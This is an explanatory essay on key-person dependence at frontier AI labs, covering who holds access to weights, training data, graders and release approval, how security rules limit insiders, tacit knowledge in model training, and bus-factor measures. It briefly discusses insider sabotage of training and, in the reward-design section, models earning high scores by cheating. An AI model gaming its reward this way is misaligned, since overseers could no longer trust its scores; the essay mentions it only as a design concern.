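# Key-person dependence and tacit knowledge in frontier AI teams

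## How a frontier AI lab divides work and access

An organisation has key-person dependence if it would lose a large part of its ability to do something if one or a few particular people left. Many organisations have some, but it matters more at frontier AI labs, the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A researcher there may have both know-how about training a model that few colleagues share and permission to change the training systems. Security rules are meant to limit what any one employee can do with such permission, but a lab may struggle to apply them to someone it cannot do without.

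How real that worry is depends on who does what inside a lab, and on who can reach which systems.

### Three stages of building a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a huge set of numbers called weights. A training program starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly as it works through a massive dataset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, sorts the know-how behind these models into pretraining, post-training and deployment.

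Pretraining is the long and expensive first run, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. The staff who prepare it choose the model's architecture (how its parts connect), the algorithm that adjusts the weights, the mix of documents and the filters that keep some documents out. Their choices determine what the model knows and how capable it becomes for a given amount of computing power. Know-how matters a great deal here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Mistakes and tampering at this stage are also hard to find afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that a bad change to the data ends up inside the model's learned behaviour, where there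 is no altered line of code for a security tool to flag.

Post-training turns the raw model into a usable product. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Staff at this stage write example answers, design practice tasks and decide how to score the results. They can change the model's manner, what it refuses to do and what it treats as a good answer. This work usually costs little compared with pretraining, but it can make the model much more capable. Most of the data is private, so an outsider would generally need inside help to alter it. In Banerjee and Aarne's judgement, labs probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public internet.

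Deployment covers everything between a finished model and its users. Engineers compress the model so that it runs faster, connect it to tools, write the standing instructions it receives before each conversation and decide which saved version to put into service. They can therefore change which model the public gets, how well it performs and which safeguards surround it. Checking the model is easier at this stage than during training, because a lab can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the approved version and compare the running copy against it. The weights change constantly during training, and Banerjee and Aarne note that this leaves no stable fingerprint to compare with. A lab therefore has to put more trust in its staff during the stages that shape the model most.

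### Six kinds of access

Each of these jobs requires permissions. Some let a person read a system's data, which is enough to steal it, while others let a person change the system. Six kinds of permission matter most.

| Kind of access | What it covers | What its holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The saved files that make up a model | Copy the model, or swap one version for another |
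| Training code | The programs that run the training | Change how the next model learns, or spoil a run |
| Training data | Document collections, machine-written text, data filters | Add or remove what the model learns from |
| Reward and grading set-up | Human ratings, practice tasks, automated graders, tests | Change what counts as a good answer or a passed test |
| Compute clusters | The machines that train and store models | Start and stop runs, or reach the files on the machines |
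| Release approval | The authority to put a model into use | Let a model out, or hold it back |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls the weights an AI organisation's crown jewels, since whoever has them gets the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. The other five kinds of access deserve as much attention when the concern is tampering. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a rogue insider could undermine later models through the machine-written training text, the practice tasks, the tests, the training code or the AI systems that grade answers. Access to the machines can provide several other kinds of access at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies physical or digital access to computing hardware as a possible weak point for training systems, stored weights and code repositories.

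Less senior staff also have these kinds of access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though the account is second-hand, from a Chinese news source cited by Reuters, and few details are public. People have also done damage with read access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. Some senior researchers differ from other staff in having broad access, meaning standing permission to read or change systems at several stages of a model's development.

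### Why founders and early researchers collect permissions

Broad access is partly left over from a company's early days. In a start-up of ten people, one person may write the training code, choose the data and launch the run, and so needs nearly everything in the table. As the company hires and roles narrow, nobody has a pressing reason to remove the old permissions, because the person still works there and nothing has gone wrong. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for periodic reviews of who holds which privileges, because the need for a privilege can change as an organisation's work and technology change. Without these reviews, people can keep permissions for years after they stop needing them.

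Pretraining ideas also often need broad access within a research team, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, because people have to implement them, see what happens and try again. A researcher trying to work out why a run failed may want to look at the code, the data and the machines in the same afternoon.

Rank also helps people gain access. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that would question it. Their precedents are the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, which concern weak accountability in general and involve no AI lab. Labs do not usually publish who holds which permission. It is therefore a plausible inference from these pressures that founders and early researchers hold unusually broad access, but no public record from a named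 company confirms it.

Tighter security may make key-person dependence worse. *AI Security Priorities* reports that RAND's 2024 advice prioritises cutting the number of people with access to sensitive systems. This gives thieves fewer targets, but it also concentrates access. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting work on the filters that screen training data among separate teams, to limit how many insiders understand the whole process. They note that this concentrates power among the few researchers who do.

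Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report describes an invented lab where a researcher on the data team wants to know how a secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. Under a need-to-know custom, the head of the training team sends her a summary instead. At the fourth of the report's five security levels, two authorised people must approve even the summary. Each step makes the recipe harder to steal but also means that fewer people have seen all of it. The scenario is based on a literature review and on a workshop and follow-up interviews with twenty experts, so it shows what stricter security would involve, not what any real lab does.

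### Three rules for limiting what one person can do

Security practice has three long-standing rules for keeping any one employee from doing too much alone. NIST's catalogue covers all three. NIST published the current, fifth revision in 2020 and issued a minor update in August 2025.

Separation of duties means that no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive action, so a malicious insider would need an accomplice. NIST asks an organisation to identify and document the duties that need different people, and then to set its system permissions to match. A standard example is that the staff who grant access should not also run the audit records that would reveal its misuse. NIST also warns that a breach of the rule can span several systems, so an organisation has to check them together. At an AI lab, a researcher's permissions might look harmless in the data store, the code repository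 and the release system separately, but together let that researcher carry out every step from training data to public release.

Least privilege means that users, and programs acting for them, get only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". A different rule, separation of duties, limits which permissions one person may combine.

Dual authorisation means that an action needs the approval of at least two people. NIST also calls it two-person control and recommends that organisations consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to weigh the risk of requiring a second approval where public safety calls for an immediate response.

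An accounts office can use all three. Under separation of duties, one clerk adds new suppliers to the system and another releases the payments, so neither can invent a company and pay it alone. Under least privilege, the clerk who adds suppliers cannot open the payroll files, because the job does not require it. Under dual authorisation, any payment above a set sum needs the signatures of two managers. *CC Separation of Duties*, guidance from the US state of Missouri, describes separation of duties in computing, where different people develop, test and administer a system.

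By the same logic, an AI lab would not let one person change the training data, approve the change and release the resulting model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise any change to datasets or data filters and any release into production, and that the lab log who approved each release and what testing was done. They admit that many of their measures slow work enough to put companies off adopting them.

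*CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, the part of the NIST catalogue that governs changes to systems, also requires both approvers under dual authorisation to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. If only one person at a lab understands some part of the training recipe, a second signature on that person's change shows that someone else saw it but does little to check whether it is correct. Rotating the approvers is harder still, because it takes a pool of people who understand the work.

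### The argument in six premises

The concern about key people in AI labs combines claims about knowledge, money and power. Set out one at a time, they are these:

1. Some of the know-how essential to training frontier models is tacit: people use it but have not put it, or cannot put it, fully into words.
2. Few people at any one lab hold that know-how, so the lab's bus factor (the smallest number of departures that would stall a project) is low.
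3. Those people are costly to replace. The cost covers the output, time and money that the lab loses between a departure and the point at which others do the work as well.
4. That cost makes their access hard to revoke, whether or not they leave.
5. The same cost gives them leverage over controls, the ability to get a security or oversight rule waived, weakened or delayed because refusing would be costly to the lab.
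6. Knowledge transfer, through documentation, successor training and shared work, can weaken the dependence.

The argument works only if its early premises are all true at once. Know-how shared by two hundred colleagues doesn't make any of them hard to replace, however tacit it is. The lab also has no access to revoke if a scarce specialist has none to sensitive systems.

Premises 4 and 5 describe different events. Premise 4 can hold even if the researcher asks for nothing. For example, a security team may leave an old permission in place because it fears disrupting a training run. Premise 5 concerns the rules themselves, and a researcher can gain an exemption by asking for one or by ignoring the rule and waiting to see who objects. Some people would welcome that kind of leverage as a check on leaders who might misuse AI.

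Premises 1, 2, 3 and 6 are empirical claims about how much know-how remains unwritten, how many people hold it, how much a lab loses when one of them leaves, and how well teaching spreads the know-how. Labs keep most of the answers private. Premises 4 and 5 are predictions about incentives. They concern what managers will do when enforcing a rule might make them lose someone they need, and what that person could gain from the managers' reluctance. These predictions can be tested too, but only with evidence of how people behave under pressure.

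## Tacit knowledge in model training

The argument that frontier AI teams depend on key people starts from the claim that some of the know-how essential to training frontier models is tacit. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his 1966 example of face recognition. People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, yet they usually cannot explain how they do it. A police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines helps a witness show others a face, but only because the witness can match the drawings to the remembered features, and that matching is never put into words.

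Polanyi also held that written knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, because readers have to understand and apply it. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued in 1995 that people can convert tacit knowledge into explicit forms, such as models and hypotheses. Another, Haridimos Tsoukas, objected to treating it as content waiting to be converted. An AI lab that hopes to protect itself against departures by writing everything down is relying on Nonaka and Takeuchi's view.

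### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins writes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) that scientists can pass on tacit knowledge through personal contact even when formulae, diagrams and instructions do not convey it. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of how people deal with one another. For example, someone may keep a trick secret or not realise that a newcomer needs to know it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is in the body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people absorb it by taking part, as drivers learn a city's habits about when to give way. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, explains that Collins locates collective knowledge in society and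 treats individuals as parasites that feed on it. Collins's examples include craft knowledge that sometimes doesn't spread between laboratories unless people travel between them.

Training a model takes little bodily skill, so somatic knowledge matters least here. One researcher can be the only person with a piece of relational knowledge, which makes the lab depend on them. Collective knowledge is shared, so a team that loses one member keeps most of it, though the person who leaves may gradually lose touch with it.

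### Four reasons a newcomer may lack know-how

People who talk about tacit knowledge at AI labs often run together four situations. They have different consequences when someone leaves.

| Kind of know-how | Why a newcomer lacks it | Example in model training | What the lab loses if the only expert leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpressible | Nobody can put it into words | A feel for when a run is about to go wrong | All of it, until someone else develops the same feel |
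| Undocumented | Somebody could write it down, but nobody has | Why the team dropped a data source two years ago | All of it, unless colleagues can work it out again |
| Secret | The lab has a record but restricts who may read it | The exact recipe for the current model | Little, if enough colleagues may read the record |
| Practice-dependent | The record is open to the newcomer, who still needs practice to use it | A guide to rescuing a failed run | The expert's speed and judgement, though the record remains |

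Inexpressible and undocumented know-how both count as tacit. Secret know-how can be fully codified, meaning that a competent stranger could use the record if the lab shared it. When a rival learns a secret recipe by hiring a researcher, this does not show whether the recipe was hard to write down. Practice-dependent know-how combines an explicit document with the tacit skill of using it.

### Copying a laser

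The classic study concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at higher pressure than earlier designs. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed other laboratories as they tried to build their own. There were few enough laboratories for him to interview people at each one in depth while events were fresh. He could also judge success easily, since a laser either works or doesn't. The equipment cost only about £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, so a lack of money or machinery would explain few failures.

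Collins later summarized the results in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, in a passage quoted on the web page *Collins*. No scientist built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded got an essential part of the knowledge through personal contact, and contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes a laser that needed a large capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Scientists who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Scientists who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work.

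The diagram was not enough, as Collins found, but one sentence about the length of the wire would have fixed that. He calls this mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't know what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The study shows that the written sources of the time were insufficient, but not that nobody could have written better ones.

Collins's 2001 paper describes a longer failure to reproduce a result. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals have very high quality factors, meaning that their vibrations die away very slowly. The group reported values of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere could get above about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, then hosted a Moscow colleague in their own laboratory for a week, and still could not match the Moscow values.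 They tried twenty ways of suspending one crystal before the colleague checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was poorer than he had told them.

In June 1999 he came back with another piece of sapphire. After about ninety hours' work in a week, the group measured a value above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists, who had learned the skill by working alongside him, later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. Missing know-how caused only part of the trouble, since the faulty crystal was also to blame. Collins suggests that slightly fuller experimental reports would help others repeat such work.

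### Nuclear weapons and a lost material

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, the skill could fade enough for the weapons to be partly uninvented. They interviewed current and retired weapons designers and compared the histories of several countries' bomb programmes. Designers relied heavily on judgement, above all about when to trust a computer's prediction of how a weapon would behave, and they learned it over years from experienced colleagues and nuclear tests. Later programmes often took at least as long as the first American one, even though everybody knew by then that a bomb was possible and some had obtained design information.

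The comparison between countries is hard to interpret because later programmes also differed in money, industry and access to nuclear fuel. The designers interviewed also had a professional interest in the view that testing could not safely stop. The interviews are better evidence of how designers learn than of how much knowledge a country would lose without those designers.

Auditors traced an actual loss of knowledge in the case of Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in some American warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, needed to make Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency no longer knew how. It had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, almost all the expert staff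 had retired or left, and it had dismantled the old production plant except for a small pilot facility.

The agency at first decided against developing a substitute for Fogbank, partly because it had made the material before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the extra cost was $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to work on a substitute material, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant on standby.

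One of the faults shows that know-how can be missing even though nobody forgot it. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays a 2009 account from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead. Staff rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records and produced a purer material than the original. The warhead needed the old impurity, so they changed the process to put it back. If nobody in the 1980s knew that the impurity mattered, no retiring engineer could have written it down. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge and notes that much of it becomes explicit as the science improves, as it did here.

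In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA disputed the auditors' account. It denied losing the recipe and blamed the ordinary difficulty of restarting a complex process, though it accepted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. A separate commentary by the Center argued that the audit showed terrible management, not a shortage of expertise. GAO's findings offer some support for that reading. The new plant opened about a year late, the agency had diverted money from the pilot facility meant to help staff relearn the process, and the plant's delay matched the warhead's almost exactly. Poor records and missing staff therefore made a routine job risky, and bad planning added to the cost. The agency recovered the capability after roughly eight years.

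### How much of the training craft is public

The best public evidence on tacit knowledge in model training comes from groups that publish their working methods. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, with a logbook of problems its engineers recorded as they arose. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, published *The Smol Training Playbook*, a long guide to how it trained a small, three-billion-weight model. Later that year the non-profit institute Ai2 released its Olmo 3 models along with the training data, code and intermediate versions. None of these models is a frontier model by 2026 standards. The releases show what people can write down, but frontier labs may have written down much more or much less in private.

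Choosing a data mixture means deciding how much code, mathematics and web text a model should learn from. The usual method is to train several small models that differ in one part of the mixture and compare the results. Hugging Face's guide explains how to do this, and Ai2 has published actual mixtures, so the method is public. A frontier lab's own sources, filters and proportions are mostly secret, but its staff can read them if the lab's rules allow. The team is less likely to have documented which mixtures it tried, which it rejected and why. A successor who doesn't know this history may repeat expensive mistakes.

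Diagnosing a failing run is harder to learn from written accounts. Meta's team reported at least 35 manual restarts over about two months because of hardware failures. When the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, suddenly shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved version of the model and made training adjust the weights in smaller steps. Hugging Face's team found a less obvious fault after early tests showed its new model doing worse than an older, smaller one. The team traced the gap to an error in how its software set the starting weights.

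A newcomer can learn possible causes and remedies from these accounts, but lacks the experience to guess which cause to check first while thousands of costly processors sit idle. This judgment is the field's clearest example of know-how that depends on practice. It is probably scarcest at the largest scale, because a lab does few runs of that size and only the people on duty see how each one fails.

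Researchers have to judge which small experiments will hold at scale, because testing every idea on a full-sized model would be too expensive. Some changes improve a small model but do nothing for a large one, or harm it. Published scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, forecast the overall trend well but not which particular changes will keep their advantage. A lab can find out by testing a change at several increasing sizes, and anyone can write that procedure down. But each test uses scarce computing power, so someone has to decide which ideas to test.

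Researchers often call the ability to choose well "taste", and it is arguably the hardest of the four skills to put into words. There is also little public evidence about it, since labs have little reason to publish ideas that failed. A lab could measure taste by asking researchers to predict the results of scaling trials and scoring their predictions. If a few people consistently beat their colleagues, the lab depends on them for a real skill, but if nobody does, the lab has probably mistaken luck or seniority for taste.

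The simple cases of reward design, the scoring of practice tasks in post-training, are well documented publicly. The Chinese lab DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes the rules it used to reward correct answers and some approaches that failed. Quality is harder to score than correctness. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of people's shared preference can be put into words, using 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields. It compared the predictions of models that used written criteria and automatic checks with those of models that could also learn directly from the texts and judgements. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

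Spangher and colleagues tested many competing explanations for the remainder, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. They also studied judgements of finished texts, and judging a text is a different skill from designing a reward. Their result still suggests a way to reduce dependence on one person's sense of quality, because a model can learn from many people's examples some of what no one has put into words. It helps less with foreseeing how a model might earn a high score by cheating. Designers need practice to spot new cheats, even if they have a published list of known ones.

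### The "tribal knowledge" claim

Press accounts sometimes treat it as established that leading AI researchers have knowledge that nobody can copy. One much-repeated version of this claim comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article of 27 June 2025 about Meta's attempts to hire top researchers. It reported that the few researchers who know most about AI have built up what one of them called "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* excerpts the article.

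The only evidence for that sentence is one person's description, and the excerpt doesn't name the person or give an example of the knowledge. The quotation marks cover only "tribal knowledge", so the claim that it is almost impossible to replicate may be the reporters' paraphrase. The blog's subtitle, "Knowledge Impossible to Copy", drops the "almost". Researchers also benefit from such a description when companies are bidding for them, although that doesn't make it false.

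The article then weakens the usual conclusion by describing researchers at rival companies who have lived in the same group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there. If important know-how circulates this way, it is closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which outsiders struggle to get but people at several companies share. A lab in that position could do without any one member more easily than it could do without the whole community.

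### Is the know-how merely undocumented or secret?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the first premise, arguing that labs keep their recipes secret, their staff are too busy to write notes, and outsiders mistake the result for something mysterious. The evidence favours the sceptic on one important point, that much of this knowledge can be stated. Once people found that the capacitor needed a short wire and the warhead material needed an impurity, they could state both facts plainly. Open training guides now explain much of what a newcomer might once have learned only inside a lab. There is only weak evidence that any large part of model training is strictly impossible to put into words, and research taste is the only serious candidate among the four skills.

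A lab can also depend on know-how that could have been written down but wasn't. If the only person who knows why a filter exists leaves without explaining it, the lab loses that knowledge. Asking staff to document everything won't solve this completely, because people leave out what they take for granted and can't record what they have never noticed. Training methods also change quickly, so notes go out of date. Some experts may have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. AI tools that record and summarise work may make documentation easier.

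At any given moment, therefore, some of the know-how that a frontier lab relies on is unwritten, or is written in a form that only practised people can use, but that doesn't mean it must stay that way. Successors also know for certain that their own lab has already done what they are trying to do, a certainty that the Western physicists in the sapphire case lacked. Collins found that such confidence keeps people trying for longer.

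A lab could test how much it depends on unwritten know-how by repeating the laser study on itself. It would give a competent team the written records of an old, moderately sized training run and ask the team to reproduce the result without talking to anyone who had worked on it. The places where the team got stuck would show the lab what its records leave out. No frontier lab appears to have published the results of such a test.

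## Bus factor: counting the people a project cannot lose

No matter how much of the craft of training models is unwritten, a lab depends on particular people only if few of its staff know it. Software engineers measure this dependence with the bus factor (or "truck factor"), the number of colleagues a bus would have to hit before the work stopped.

People worried about projects depending on one person before the bus factor existed as a measure. In 1994 a NIST employee posted a made-up report of Guido van Rossum's death to the mailing list for Python, the programming language he created. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on one man.

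### Counting authors in a project's history

A small team usually knows who could stand in for whom. On a large project nobody may have the full picture, so researchers have tried to calculate it from the record that software teams keep of every change to their code. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, published a widely used method. Their program lists a project's source files, leaves out code that came from other projects, and merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person. It then gives each developer a score for each file they have changed:

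degree of authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

- FA (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if someone else did.
- DL (deliveries) is the number of changes the developer has made to the file.
- AC (acceptances) is the number of changes that everyone else has made to it.

Creating a file adds nearly as much to a developer's score as seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, since the developer may not know the newer parts, but because of the logarithm, each extra change lowers it less than the one before. The starting value and the three weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

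A developer counts as an author of a file if their score for it is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file. Suppose Priya created a file and has changed it 10 times, Tom has changed it 20 times and Lena once. Their scores are 5.04, 5.78 and 2.35. Priya's score is 87% of Tom's, so both are authors, while Lena's is below both thresholds. By this measure, the file is safe as long as Priya or Tom stays.

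The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, followed by whoever has the most among those left, and so on, until fewer than half the files still have an author. The bus factor is the number of people removed. The program uses this shortcut because an earlier method, which tried every combination of departures, could handle only about 30 developers. The shortcut may overestimate the bus factor, since losing some smaller group might also leave fewer than half the files with an author, but it can't underestimate it for a given list of authors.

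Avelino and colleagues ran the program on 133 popular open-source projects. The bus factor was 2 or less for 65% of them, including 34% where it was 1. The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel.

### How far to trust the number

The researchers then asked developers about their results on the projects' public pages and got usable replies from 62 projects. Among the projects that gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the program had identified the main developers. Only 53% agreed, even partly, that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that others could take over, and in two projects others already had. The method is therefore better at identifying who wrote the code than at predicting what happens when they leave.

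Two larger studies examined projects that had lost everyone the program identified as essential. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found that this had happened to 16% of 1,932 popular projects and that 41% of those recovered, usually because one new main developer stepped in. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many less popular ones. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those had attracted a new one. Both studies counted developers as gone after a year without contributions, so some of these projects may simply have reached a natural end. Volunteers also behave differently from paid staff, and one developer told the 2016 researchers that the project would just hire more people if the key ones left.

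Developers also pointed out flaws in the calculation. Someone who wrote most of the code years ago and has since moved on still counts as an author of it. The program also gives every file equal weight, which can distort the result badly. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 when the program included the thousands of short installation recipes that contributors send in, and 2 when it left them out. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) uses a newer formula that lowers a developer's score as time passes since their last change, and it ranks files by importance alongside the count. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) explains that if one person contributes under several names, the project's knowledge seems more widely spread than it is, so merging the names can only lower the bus factor.

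Different methods can also give very different bus factors for the same project. Lisan and Norris (2024), in *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, got values of 5, 10, 12 and 29 for Hypre, a library for scientific computing. Its principal developer counted 17 key developers but said that, in the worst case, the project could lose only 3 and still carry on. Lisan and Norris judged the methods by how close they came to 17, which favoured the method that gave 12. The method that gave 5 comes closest to 3, which is the more relevant figure for anyone worried about a project stalling. A lab would be unwise to rely on a single calculated figure.

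### What code history leaves out

People also learn about a project, and pass on what they know, without changing any code. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a senior engineer who hardly writes code but reviews other people's and takes part in discussions. A measure based on code history could leave this engineer off the list of key people, even though they may know more about the project than anyone. The same could easily happen to a research lead at an AI lab who decides which experiments to run.

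Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers and surveyed 269. Survey respondents ranked code changes as the most important way of creating and sharing knowledge, followed by code reviews, with test cases, documentation and meetings lower. The researchers then built a method that counts reviews and meetings as well as code changes and assumes that knowledge of a file halves in about five months. They tested it on 13 projects at JetBrains, a software company, against estimates from engineers who worked on them. The new method was off by 5.46 people on average and the 2016 method by 5.80, so neither was accurate. The calculations found only about 39% of the key people the engineers named. Just 14 engineers answered and most projects had little review data, so the test is weak evidence of how much counting reviews and meetings would help in general.

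Most respondents also thought a project would get into trouble before 20% of its files had lost everyone who knew them. The 2016 method sets the threshold at more than half. If the engineers are right, the method's bus factors are too high, and the 65% finding understates how many projects depend on one or two people.

The interviews showed that work on a large project can stall when nobody understands one critical module. One interviewee described needing six person-months to get a project back on track, and others had to rewrite parts of a system from scratch. An average over all the files hides this risk, because most of the project may look well staffed.

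### Counting functions instead of files

For an AI lab, it makes more sense to count the jobs that have to get done than the files. Take an invented team of four senior people who between them cover six functions:

| Function | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Data mixture | A |
| Debugging training runs | A, B |
| Reward design | C |
| Evaluation | C, D |
| Weight-storage administration | A |
| Release approval | A, C |

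Suppose, as in the 2016 method, that the team stalls when more than half of its functions have nobody left to do them. If A leaves, the team loses two of its six functions, the data mixture and weight storage. If C leaves too, it also loses reward design and release approval. That is four of the six, so the bus factor is 2. The team would lose fewer functions if any other pair left. Without A and B, for example, it would lose three, which is exactly half, so it would not stall.

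If the team instead stalls as soon as any essential function has nobody left to do it, the bus factor drops to 1, because A's departure alone leaves nobody to set the data mixture, and C's leaves nobody to design rewards. This rule suits a lab better, since a lab that can evaluate models but can't train them can't do its main work. But the answer depends on what the lab calls essential. In almost any team, a manager who divides the work finely enough can find some task that only one person can do. Before worrying about a bus factor of 1, a lab should ask how long it could manage without the missing function.

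### The access bus factor

The first four functions in the table mostly require know-how, while weight-storage administration and release approval mostly require permission. The access bus factor (not a standard term) is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave nobody with the credentials and approval rights the work requires.

The bus factor for know-how can differ from the bus factor for access. Under the more-than-half rule, the know-how functions have a bus factor of 3, because it takes three departures, such as those of A, B and C, to leave three of the four functions without anyone. The access functions have a bus factor of 2, because A and C together hold every permission. The gap can be much wider. Ten engineers may know how to run a storage system when only one of them has the administrator's password, or forty people may be able to open the files that define the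 data mixture when only one can explain the choices in them.

Open-source projects, for example, often separate the right to contribute from the right to publish. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) describes npm, a large public collection of reusable JavaScript code, where many people may contribute to a package but only its maintainers can release a new version. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) describes some other collections where a package's name includes its author's name, so nobody else can carry on under that name unless the author hands over access. In a 2019 study, Avelino and colleagues asked people who had rescued abandoned projects what obstacles they had faced. Of the 27 who answered, 5 named the difficulty of getting access to the main code repository, the second most common obstacle after lack of time. They were able and willing to do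 the work but still needed permission from someone who had left.

A company is usually better placed, because it owns its systems and an administrator can reassign a departing employee's account. That only works if there is a second administrator. In the example, only A can administer the stored weights, so nobody else on the team can reassign A's account if A disappears or refuses to do it.

Dependence on one person is dangerous when that person alone understands a system and alone has access to it. If only one expert understands a system but colleagues can also operate it, the lab can withdraw the expert's access and still ask for advice. If one person has the only password to a system that others understand, the lab can give a colleague access, and the colleague can start work at once. Neither remedy works when one person has both the knowledge and the access. Taking away their access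 stops the work, and giving it to someone else doesn't restart it, because nobody else knows what to do. Mistakes and sabotage are also harder to catch, since no colleague can properly check the person's changes.

A comes close to this position as the only person who can set the data mixture and the only one who can administer the stored weights. If the lab withdraws A's access to the weights, nobody can run the storage system, and if A resigns in protest, the lab also loses the only person who can set the data mixture. C is less of a problem because, although the lab would struggle to replace C's skill at reward design, A can also approve releases. An illness or a stolen password would expose the same weakness even if A had no bad intentions.

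### Where the count breaks down

A bus factor gives the number of people who would have to leave but not the chance that they will leave together. Suppose a lab depends on two researchers and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. If they would only leave together, it is 10%, and the lab is no safer than if it depended on one person. Senior AI researchers do sometimes leave in groups, often to start a company, so a lab can't assume their decisions are independent.

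Lisan and Norris tried a method that removes random groups of developers, increasing the group size from one until more than half the files have lost nearly all their authors. The results differed with each run, and people who leave together are rarely a random sample. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) presents a more useful tool, which lets a manager choose who leaves and recalculates the bus factor for every part of the project. A lab could use the same idea to see what it would lose if a whole team or a group of old friends left.

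Some tasks also need knowledge that no one person has. The table lists A and B for debugging, and the calculation assumes that either could do it alone. But perhaps A understands the data and B the hardware, and they can diagnose a failing run only by working together. Release approval might also need two people, if the lab requires dual authorisation and only A and C can approve. A's departure alone would then stop four of the six functions (debugging, releases, the data mixture and weight storage), and the bus factor under the more-than-half rule would fall from 2 to 1, even though the names in the table are the same. A two-person rule therefore makes a lab more dependent on its approvers unless it has more of them than the rule requires.

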